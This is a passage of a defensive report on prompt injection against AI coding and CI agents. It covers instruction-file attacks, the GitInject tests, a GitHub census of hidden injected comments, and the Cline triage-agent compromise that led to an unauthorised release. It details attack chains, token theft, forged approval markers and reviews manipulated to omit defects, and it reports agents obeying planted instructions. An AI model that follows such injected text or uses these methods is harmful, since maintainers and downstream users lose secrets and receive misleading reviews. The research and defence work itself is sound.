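The rule has to cover every folder, because Codex collects instruction files from several levels. It also has to cover AGENTS.override.md, which Codex uses instead of AGENTS.md when a folder has both. The rule doesn't cover a file that a dependency writes on the developer's machine, or one that a developer downloads for private use. It also comes too late if an agent loads the instruction file from an unmerged pull request.

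Some Unicode characters are invisible on the screen but still reach the model, so a line that looks harmless to a reviewer can contain a hidden command. Many editors can display these characters, and a short script in a pre-commit hook or a CI job can reject them, with exceptions for the emoji and languages that need some of them. This check is easy to add and worth having, but it would not have stopped any of AIShellJack's payloads, which were all visible. Instructions can also be hidden in file types that a reviewer doesn't open, such as images. Researchers demonstrated this with Ghostcommit, which is covered in Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026).

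Automatic detectors have an unusual difficulty with instruction files, because the harmless ones are full of commands too. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 ordinary files and 100 copies with a planted instruction:

| Detector | Hostile files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
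| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PIShield perhaps offers the best balance. But if one downloaded file in a hundred were hostile, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct, because harmless files would far outnumber hostile ones. Most alarms from a blocking review hook can be false for the same reason. A detector could still be useful to a team with only a few instruction files that can read every one it flags.

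### Limiting what an obedient agent can do

Asking the developer to approve each command would have interrupted most of the AIShellJack attacks, but it is easy to get around. In another test, Liu and colleagues planted instructions for the agent to write the harmful command into a program file instead of running it in the terminal. The agent wrote a file containing parts of the attack in 88.2% of 314 attempts. A developer who later started the program would run the command without seeing an approval prompt.

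Lists of forbidden commands can also miss hostile requests. In the experiment by Bouras and colleagues, these requests were for ordinary actions that the task didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. With a standard list of dangerous commands and files, 46 of 75 attacks succeeded, compared with 47 without any list. A person who approves commands by hand would face the same problem, because each action looks like normal maintenance.

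Their own system, CapScope, brought the number down to 3. Before any agent reads the repository's files, a model sees only the developer's request and the file names, and proposes which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this proposal into a fixed upper limit on permissions, and each agent receives only its own part of them. For example, the agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, even if the test output contains hostile instructions to do so.

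A single policy for all the agents let 33 attacks through, even when it was written for the task, because every agent had the permissions that any of them needed. All three attacks that got past CapScope came through AGENTS.md. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 with no restrictions, and took 316 seconds on average instead of 145. The experiment used one small model and five small repairs, so it is hard to predict how much CapScope would reduce completed repairs or increase running time in a real project.

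Teams sometimes try to set such limits in the instruction file, for example with a line that forbids network access. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using Claude Code's own hooks to block anything the agent must never do. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* likewise advises Codex users to put enforceable limits in the settings and keep AGENTS.md for guidance.

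A sandbox enforces its limits regardless of the model's output. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Codex*, the agent has no network access by default, and on a developer's machine the operating system typically confines it to the current project. This should stop most data theft and protect keys stored elsewhere. The sandbox doesn't stop an agent from writing bad code inside the project, which is why NVIDIA's attack worked with the internet turned off.

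The 33 tasks in which Claude Code gave up on the attacker's package suggest another measure, which is to let a team's machines install packages only from a server that holds approved ones. A planted name should then fail in the same way, both on the developer's laptop and later in CI. Some agents may look for another source, so the network rules also have to block the public package servers.

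## Automatic review of outside contributions: the GitInject tests

Suppose the online shop publishes its discount-code module as open source and adds an AI reviewer to CI, so that contributors get comments within minutes. A reviewer in a commit hook mostly reads the developer's own work while the developer is at the computer. In CI, the change may come from a stranger, and the job starts automatically, with nobody there to answer a trust question or stop a suspicious command.

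The agent also holds different credentials from an agent on a laptop. It usually can't reach a developer's own files and logins, which makes it safer in that respect. But it has a temporary repository token, which GitHub creates for each job, and often a key for the model provider. If the token lets an attacker change the module's code, the damage can spread to everyone who installs the next release.

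Giving the agent fewer tools doesn't always prevent harm. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a simplified version of a job that labelled bug reports for OpenAI's Codex project. The job copied each report's title and text into the agent's prompt, so a hostile report could steer the agent. It then passed the agent's answer to an ordinary code step. Even an agent without tools could do harm if that step acted on whatever the agent had written.

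### Real jobs in temporary repositories

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) tested what a stranger can do to such an agent. The attacker can open a pull request from a fork (a personal copy of the repository), file bug reports and post comments, but can't push to the main branch or see the repository's secrets. No maintainer has to approve the job before it starts.

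For each run, a program created a new public GitHub repository with some code, a review workflow and the keys the workflow needed. It then opened a pull request or bug report containing the attack, and GitHub ran the real workflow. The program checked the outcome, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment, and then deleted the repository. The tests used ordinary code to check most outcomes because hostile text can't manipulate it into giving a wrong result. Deciding whether a review had missed a defect took judgment, so a model scored those reviews and the researchers checked every score they reported.

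The GitInject tests covered eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack fit every workflow, and some attacks had two versions, so there were 23 combinations. Each combination ran five times with each model tested, and in 15 of the 23 the attack worked on at least one model.

A search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's ready-made agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. These figures show that the tools are popular, but not how many projects let strangers start the agent without approval, so the number of exposed projects is unknown.

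### Why simulators missed the attacks that worked

Researchers often test agents in simulators, where mock tools return prepared answers. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of CI attacks in three simulators and compared the results with live runs on GitHub. Of the 69 combinations of attack, model and task they compared, 14 succeeded in the live runs.

| Simulator | Working attacks missed | Failed attacks reported as working | Agreement with live runs |
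|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 (15%) | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did.

The simulator misses attacks because it does not reproduce some details of the machine that runs the job. When a real GitHub job downloads the project, the standard download step stores the repository token in the local Git settings for later steps to use. An agent that obeys an instruction to look there finds a working token. The simulated machine has no such setting, so the same command returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack, even though the model followed the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo also made the opposite error, counting some attempts to send data to an outside server as successes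 although the real job's network rules blocked them.

The researchers picked six of the ten attack tasks because those tasks depend on details like these, so the miss rates partly reflect that choice. They also acknowledge that a simulator with a more realistic machine would narrow the gap. None of the three was designed for CI, and AgentDojo's results for office assistants aren't affected.

Live testing also exposed a false lead that a simulator would probably have reported as a serious vulnerability. Claude had suggested hiding instructions in the output of a failing test, which a repair agent would read. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. When the team repeated the attack from a stranger's fork, the repair job never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow requires.

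### The contributor writes the reviewer's instructions

When a pull request arrives, the job downloads the project as it would look after the merge, including any CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md that the contributor has added or changed. The harness loads that file as project guidance before the review begins. An unmerged contribution can therefore supply instructions to the agent that reviews it. In the AIShellJack experiment, by contrast, the hostile file was already part of the developer's project.

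Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions therefore doesn't help. Anthropic's ready-made agent even includes an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, though the model cannot distinguish a file written by the project's owner from one written by a stranger.

Isbarov and colleagues compared this route with hostile text in pull requests and bug reports. The table counts attacks that succeeded in all five runs. It leaves out the tests of Cline's agent and an attack meant to run up the owner's bill.

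| Model | Text in a pull request or bug report | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

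Six of the nine models resisted everything in the first column, but seven followed both instruction files. Only claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted everything in the first column and both instruction files. They were the newest Claude and GPT models in the test, but the newest Gemini model followed both files, so the results don't establish that the problem is going away.

The wording of the attacks made little difference. In a test with claude-sonnet-4-5, the team had another model rewrite two attacks in ten ways each. All 20 versions worked in an instruction file, but none worked in a pull request description. The strongest evidence comes from three Gemini models, which never revealed the key for Google's model when the request for it was in the pull request description, but always did when the same words were in GEMINI.md.

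The same two attacks on Claude also worked through CLAUDE.md in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code hosts. On Hugging Face, a plain pull request description was enough to steal the token every time. The team wrote both workflows itself, so the results don't describe GitLab's own AI product.

### GitHub's usual protection

For pull requests from forks, GitHub's standard trigger (the rule that starts a job) keeps the repository's secrets out of the job. This works well against hostile code but less well against hostile instructions, because an agent may still have a repository token, and its review may affect whether the change is accepted.

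An AI reviewer also needs a key for its model, which projects normally store as a secret. Isbarov and colleagues therefore switched Google's workflow to a trigger that makes secrets available, an option Google documents with a security warning. Stealing the Gemini key depended on that switch. The Claude and Codex workflows kept the standard trigger, and the paper doesn't explain how they would get their keys for a pull request from a fork. If a project keeps GitHub's standard protection, its AI reviewer may not be able to run on outsiders' pull requests at all, which would also stop these attacks. The projects most at risk are probably those that have loosened this protection to give every contributor an automatic review.

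A thief also gains more from some credentials than from others. The repository token expires when the job ends, so the thief has to use it quickly, but a model key keeps working until its owner revokes it.

### A review that leaves out the defect

In one kind of attack in the study, a pull request added a security module with a planted weakness and an instruction file that told the reviewer to leave that type of problem to another team. This attack needs no stolen credential and no command. Claude followed the restriction, described the relevant code as properly handled, and raised only points unrelated to security. In a control run without the instruction file, Claude flagged the weakness.

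The attack is hard to spot because real projects have rules like this. A company may well send all its cryptography code to specialists and tell the general reviewer to skip it. To spot the attack, a maintainer reading the instruction file would have to know that the specialist team doesn't exist.

The simplest attack runs up the project's bill. A stranger submits a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks the agent for a very long answer. This worked on all four agents, including the one using claude-opus-4-7, where it cost the project $1.11 per pull request. Even a refusal cost $0.32, because the model still has to read the text. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111. For most companies that is more of a nuisance than a danger, but a volunteer project might notice the expense.

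### What each defence costs

Isbarov and colleagues then added defences to the workflows and tested these with the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a real vulnerability or a missing test. They counted an attack as remaining if it still achieved its original goal.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5/5 | 9/9 |
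| Token not stored after the download | 5/5 | 6/9 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4/5 | 5/9 |
| Markdown files removed before the review | 4/5 | 3/9 |
| Recommended set: the three measures above together | 4/5 | 2/9 |
| Recommended set plus an author filter | 3/5 | 0/9 |
| Author filter alone | 4/5 | 0/9 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4/5 | 9/9 |

The first measure is to add one line, `persist-credentials: false`, to the GitHub step that downloads the project. It stops that step from leaving the token on disk, and it didn't impair any of the five tasks. Projects should use it even without an AI reviewer, unless a later step needs the stored token. It doesn't protect the key for Google's model, which the agent's program holds in memory.

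Taking away the agent's command line blocked the theft of that key as well. It didn't stop the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment, because a model can overlook a defect without using any tools. Removing the Markdown files stopped the three of those attacks that relied on an instruction file, but it also hides the project's documentation, so the reviewer can't check whether the shop's help page still matches the code.

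Filtering Markdown files may not be enough for long. Google's agent also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's accepts custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The GitInject tests didn't cover these as attack routes. Vendors keep adding such features, so a project that maintains its own list of dangerous files has to update it with every release.

The researchers argue that the underlying problem will last, because an instruction file that the agent could ignore would be useless. But a harness could load these files from the shared branch instead of the pull request. The agent would still follow the project's real rules, and it would treat the contributor's version as just another changed file to review. The disadvantage is small. If a pull request changes the rules, the agent would review it under the old ones. The vendor is better placed than each project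 to make this change, because it knows which files its agent loads.

Two attacks still worked against the recommended set of defences, one that runs up the project's bill and one that uses the pull request description to ask for a favourable review. The second worked only on gpt-4o-mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a project that combined the recommended defences with one of the stronger models would have been vulnerable only to the first.

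An author filter starts the agent only for people on a trusted list. It blocked all nine attacks because all nine came from strangers, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle attacks from trusted accounts. On these tests, the filter alone gave the same protection as the full combination of measures and allowed one more task to be completed. The other measures are still useful as a backup, for instance when a hostile instruction file has already been merged or an attacker has taken over a trusted contributor's account. The task score of 4/5 also understates the filter's drawback for an open-source project, where most people who would benefit from a quick automatic review aren't on the list.

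### Why advisory-only permissions don't repair the review

All nine attacks still achieved their original goals when the agent had advisory-only permissions, which let it comment on a pull request but not merge it. The agent still loaded the contributor's instructions, could post a token in a public comment, and left the planted weakness out of its review. A person now made the final decision, but the review they were given was misleading.

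A developer can ignore a false alarm from an advisory reviewer like drep's but can't see when a warning is missing. Limiting the agent to advice is still worthwhile, because a manipulated agent with more permissions might merge the change itself. However, maintainers have to read the code as if the AI had not reviewed it.

GitHub can also require a maintainer's approval before any job runs for an outside contributor. Isbarov and colleagues left this out of the table because the review is then no longer fully automatic. Every attack fails if the maintainer refuses, since the agent never starts, but an approved agent runs with the same weaknesses. Approval therefore helps only if someone checks the pull request first, especially any changes to instruction files. That takes much less time than a full review, so it seems a reasonable choice for a project that gets a few outside contributions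 a week.

### What five runs can and can't show

An attack that fails five times may still work on the sixth attempt. For zero successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, which the team used, is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). With five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43%, so the two zeros for claude-opus-4-7 in the instruction-file column are each compatible with an attack that succeeds two times in five. The team would have needed 73 runs without a success to bring the upper limit below 5%. By the same calculation, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

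The real success rates are probably closer to 0% or 100%. The team reported GitHub results for 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model, and in each one the attack succeeded in either all five runs or none. If many attacks worked about a third of the time, some results should have been mixed.

A bigger limitation is the small number of attacks, so a clean result in the GitInject tests shows only that a model withstood those particular ones. GPT-5.4 resisted two instruction files and two hostile descriptions, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it followed 12.6% of a much more varied set of injections. Zhu and colleagues reported some of their highest attack success rates against GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5 in Codex, although their attack hid harmful code in the project instead of giving the agent instructions.

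The results may also be out of date. The team told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the vulnerabilities before publishing the attacks, and any of these companies may have changed its product since.

### How well newer models resist

All three vendors have released stronger models since these tests. Most published results for these models cover injections in content that an agent reads, such as web pages, emails and code. Good scores on such tests may not carry over to instruction files, which GPT-5.5 still often obeyed in the tests by Wang's team.

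*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate was 2.5% for coding tasks, some of which involved reviewing pull requests, and 4.8% for office-style tool use.

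These rates are per attempt, and a determined attacker can make many attempts. People eventually found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

The competition report calls its rates an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, but this bound doesn't account for better attackers. In a copy of the competition, OpenAI had both people and its automated attacker, GPT-Red, attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the people.

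OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to train its models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra and Luna, smaller models in the same family, failed slightly less often, at 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI used the same kind of attacker in both training and testing Astra, so the improvement may be smaller against unfamiliar attacks.

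Astra did less well in an outside test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a stranger who can open pull requests can make that many attempts.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Astra came out three months later, so the result doesn't show which of the two models is more resistant to injection. Comparisons between vendors are difficult anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another Gray Swan test, in which an automated attacker inserts injections into 85 recorded agent sessions. Gray Swan trained that attacker against Claude models,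 which probably makes other companies' models look somewhat better than they are.

Strong models also do well against real attacks that people have left on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 of them on five models. Four models never carried out an injected instruction, while a small, fast one did in about a fifth of the cases. Because small models are cheap, projects tend to choose them for jobs that run on every new bug report.

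The models sometimes resisted by returning no answer. Claude Opus did this in 22 of the 43 replays and Claude Sonnet in 16, and a few of these refusals remained after the researchers removed the hidden text. If a project's workflow fails open, letting a change through when the reviewer returns nothing, an attacker may only need text that makes the model refuse.

High scores also depend on the setting. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 models, including Astra, as robot controllers, and they followed between 82% and 91% of indirect injections. The percentages suggest only about 11 injection cases per set-up, and controlling a robot is very different from reviewing a pull request. Still, these results are so far from Astra's 99.79% that a project shouldn't rely on a vendor's general score. The GitInject program and its attacks are public, so maintainers can run them against a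 copy of their own workflow in a temporary repository and repeat the test whenever they change the model.

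## Attacks found in real repositories: a GitHub census and the Cline release

Researchers wrote the attacks in the GitInject tests, so those results can't show how often strangers try such attacks on real projects. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, published by Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo in November 2026, was the first large count. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports or requests, which anyone with an account can usually file), pull requests and comments. They also searched the README files, which introduce a project, in the two million repositories with the most stars. They found 47 attacks on AI agents.

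Attacks like these can do a lot of damage. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, a popular coding agent, apparently after taking control of an AI agent that sorted the project's issues.

### Searching for text that people can't see

Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and anything the repositories' owners had written, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, in 29 someone was reporting or discussing a security flaw, and in 12 a programmer was testing an injection filter. A keyword search can't distinguish the many people on GitHub who write about prompt injection from the few who attempt it, and it misses attacks in unusual wording or another language.

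The census therefore looked for hidden text. People can put notes in an issue as HTML comments, which GitHub never displays. An agent usually receives the raw text with these comments included, so it may read text that the maintainer doesn't see. Two language models then sorted the hidden text, and people checked what was left.

| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142.7 million |
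| Contained hidden text, after a filter removed routine bot markers | 4.9 million |
| Flagged by a fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at AI agents | 2,281 |

The template check matters because GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request. Without the check, the census would have wrongly attributed template text to contributors in 60% of the cases the stronger model had kept.

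The models were especially poor at recognising attacks. The stronger one labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but the human reviewers agreed with only 32. The reviewers found another 11 among items the model had classified as attempts to influence an agent's writing. Nobody checked the items the models had discarded, so there may be more attacks.

### Who attacks, and which agents

Most hidden text for AI agents is friendly, or at least harmless:

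| Purpose | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims an issue so that others skip it |
| Influencing what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request to write reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A rule that agents must leave one section to people |
| Attacks | 43 (2%) | A request for the job's passwords |

The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. Eleven of the attacks were copies of the same issue, which one account filed in its own repositories on a single day. The issue told agents to star all of the account's projects before working on it. Without these eleven, the rate is one in about 4.5 million. Six other attacks sent data to services that security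 researchers often use, so they may have been tests rather than thefts. Nakibly and Babo still count them because those services can receive real secrets.

An average over all of GitHub is a poor measure of the risk to a particular project, since most projects probably have no agent for a stranger to attack. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI alone received four between March and August 2026. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attackers had read the project's workflow files first.

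Twenty-four of the attacks, more than half, targeted an agent that the project itself ran. Seventeen of these targeted a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues, five targeted an agent in a CI job, and two targeted an AI reviewer. Attackers probably prefer triage agents because filing an issue takes a minute and the agent reads it straight away. A team that has secured its AI reviewer may have overlooked its triage agent, which strangers are more likely to attack.

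Stealing secrets was the most common goal, in 19 cases. One attack on Gemini CLI looked like a bug report about special characters in a key. Hidden text in the report told the agent that finds duplicate issues to store the job's repository token under a harmless-looking name, where a later step might publish it. Another 16 attacks, including the 11 requests for stars, tried to get an agent to do something else for the attacker. For example, the owner of a small chat game let a coding agent build features players requested, and one player's request included a hidden condition that the new command should secretly award that player a million points. Such an attack can work without a technical flaw if the agent builds whatever the request describes.

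The remaining eight attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, for instance, a hidden note instructed the triage agent to let the issue through, claiming that someone had already reviewed it.

README files contained only four attacks: two different texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One text told visitors' agents to buy digital tokens, and the project's lead developer had added it. A further search of 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories found no attacks, which makes sense because few maintainers want to attack their own users. Invisible Unicode characters, which appear in many demonstrations, hid an instruction to agents in only one of the two million popular READMEs.

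When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still find it.

### Replaying the attacks

The census doesn't show whether the attacks worked, so Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 to five models, with a short prompt telling the model to act as the kind of agent the attacker was targeting. The models could call tools to run commands, read files, add labels or post comments, but the tools were fake and only recorded the requests. Each model received every item twice, once with the hidden comments and once without.

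Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out any of the attacks. It carried out 8 of the 43 (19%), made up of four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Forging a verdict may work more often because it involves actions a triage agent routinely takes, such as adding a label, whereas sending passwords to an outside address is unusual.

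No attack in the collection succeeded once the HTML comments were removed, but the census covered only HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so every attack in it depended on them. Attackers could respond to such a filter by writing their instructions in visible text and hoping that no one looked closely. Still, removing the comments takes little effort, and GitHub already does it for Copilot's cloud agent.

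Each model gave one answer per item, so an attack that needed several steps was judged only on its first step. The prompts also differed from those the targeted projects use. Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8%, by the formula applied to the GitInject results.

### Hidden notes between a project's own agents

Removing every hidden comment would also break some projects' own automation. In 178 projects, agents or maintainers use such comments to leave instructions and status notes, called markers. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim before working on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If several agents have posted claims, the one that posted first gets the issue. Other markers assign work to a particular agent or flag part of a discussion for it to skip.

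This is a multi-agent pipeline whose messages pass through a public page. Nakibly and Babo counted a marker only if they found evidence that an AI agent, or software in the agent's pipeline, reads it. They dropped 526 markers that only ordinary bots or CI checks read and 502 for which they found no reader. Between June and September 2026, the practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 markers per million new issues and pull requests, while attacks showed no clear trend.

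Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. Suppose the online shop's AI reviewer posts a hidden note when it approves a change, and a second agent merges every pull request that has such a note. A stranger could open a pull request and copy in the note from an older one, and the second agent would merge it without the reviewer's approval. This works even if the second agent follows its instructions correctly, and a model trained to resist injections would be just as exposed, because the copied note looks exactly like a real one.

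In 10 projects, the census found 47 markers that record an approval, a bypassed check or a change that is ready to merge. These projects aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the software that reads a marker may check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine the code for such checks, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. Many of the projects that use markers are tiny, and the median has one star, so attackers may have had little reason to try.

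A straightforward fix is for the software to accept a marker only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For approvals, a label or check result that only maintainers can set is safer than a comment. Checking the author also solves the filtering problem, because a project can remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep its own.

### From an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent for code editors and the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent based on Claude. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the CI machine.

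The agent had few permissions in the repository, where it could only read code and write to issues. However, its job shared a cache with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. A CI cache stores files such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs can reuse them. This made it possible to get from an issue to a release in four steps:

1. An attacker opens an issue whose title contains an instruction, and the triage agent follows it and runs the attacker's code.
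2. That code replaces packages in the shared cache with altered ones.
3. The nightly release job loads the altered packages, which run with access to the credentials for publishing Cline.
4. The attacker copies the credentials and uses them to publish a release.

The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the package registries tied credentials to the publisher or the package rather than to a release type.

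The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tested the first step of the attack on a copy of the repository. He reports in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted title in every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the public competition, but its good average score was little help here because Cline's workflow pasted the title straight into the prompt and the instruction looked like a routine set-up step.

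Cline and Khan describe what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no reply, despite several more attempts |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
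| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public package registry |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a corrected version, and marks 2.3.0 as withdrawn minutes later |

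Cline believed it had revoked the token because npm's management page for the organisation showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page. Checking whether npm still accepted the token would have been a surer test.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and the link between the triage agent and the stolen token rests on outside investigation. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one issue with an injected title. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious entry point but not a certain one. The failed release jobs suggest that the attack was under way before Khan published anything, so the disclosure probably didn't prompt it. The disclosure did get the workflows removed, after private reports had achieved nothing for 39 days.

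### How much harm the release did

The only change in version 2.3.0 was a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant from Zhang and Li's study of security advisories. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The official advisory, listed in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But users hadn't asked for a program with such wide access to their machines, and the attacker could as easily have installed one that stole passwords.

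*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the faulty version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. This fits the package's usual traffic of around 90,000 downloads a week, given in a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, which works out at about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower, because CI servers also download packages automatically and one developer may install the program on several machines.

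StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's article, detected the suspicious release 14 minutes after it appeared, so most of the eight hours passed after the company had noticed the problem. Developers who wait a day before installing new versions would have avoided this release, but they also get urgent security fixes a day late.

### Which repairs break the chain

Cline removed the triage workflow and stopped using cached files in jobs that hold publishing credentials. Khan recommends removing the triage agent's command-line access, which an agent that labels issues rarely needs. Any one of these three measures would have broken the attack chain. The cache change may be the most important, because it also protects the release if an attacker takes over another job.

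Cline also says it moved its npm releases to trusted publishing, in which the CI job proves its identity to the registry each time instead of using a long-lived token that someone could steal. But this protects a package only if the registry stops accepting the old tokens. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* concludes from the package's metadata that Cline had already set up trusted publishing and that the attacker used a token to bypass it.

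Trusted publishing also doesn't check whether the job itself has been compromised. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a compromised npm package from September that carried a valid certificate of origin. Altered packages in Cline's cache would have run inside the release job, so they might have been able to publish under its identity without stealing a token.

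Other projects have had the same weakness. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) showed in November how an injection in the agent that labels Codex's issues could lead towards a tampered release of Codex, again through GitHub's cache. The census had found two hidden attacks from April on Codex's triage automation.

### How common the attacks really are

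The census would have missed the Cline attack even if it had scanned that issue, because the instruction was visible in the title. One attack in 3.3 million items is therefore a minimum for the public text it searched. Nakibly and Babo also left out instruction files, commit messages and code, and they had no access to private repositories. They had complete coverage of new issues and pull requests only from June to September 2026. For comments and earlier months, they relied on an increasingly incomplete archive, which held only about 2% of new issues by August.

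Both authors work for Radware, which sells security products and could gain from making the threat look large. Their main conclusion, however, is that attacks are rare and most hidden text is harmless. They also published every finding with the reason for its label, so others can check the count.

The frequency of attacks is a poor guide to how much protection a project needs. Most maintainers would never see an attack even if the true number were a hundred times higher. But in the Cline case, one successful attack was enough for an altered program to reach thousands of machines, and an attacker can pick a target with many users. The protection a project needs depends more on whether strangers can reach the agent and what the agent's job can access.

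Strangers can't file issues in the online shop's private repository, so the risk from such issues there is close to zero. Its public discount-code module is more exposed, particularly if many other shops install it. A triage agent there could safely suggest labels if it had no command-line access and its job shared no cache or credentials with the release. If an attacker took over such an agent, the worst result would be some wrong labels, which a maintainer can correct in a few minutes.

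## Code and documentation changes that no person reviews

Changes that no person has read can reach the shared branch even without an attacker. A team's own tools can edit a commit after the developer last looked at it, and a busy maintainer can merge a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong. In popular public projects, maintainers merge most AI-assisted pull requests with no recorded comment from anyone except the author or a bot.

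### Three ways to skip the reader

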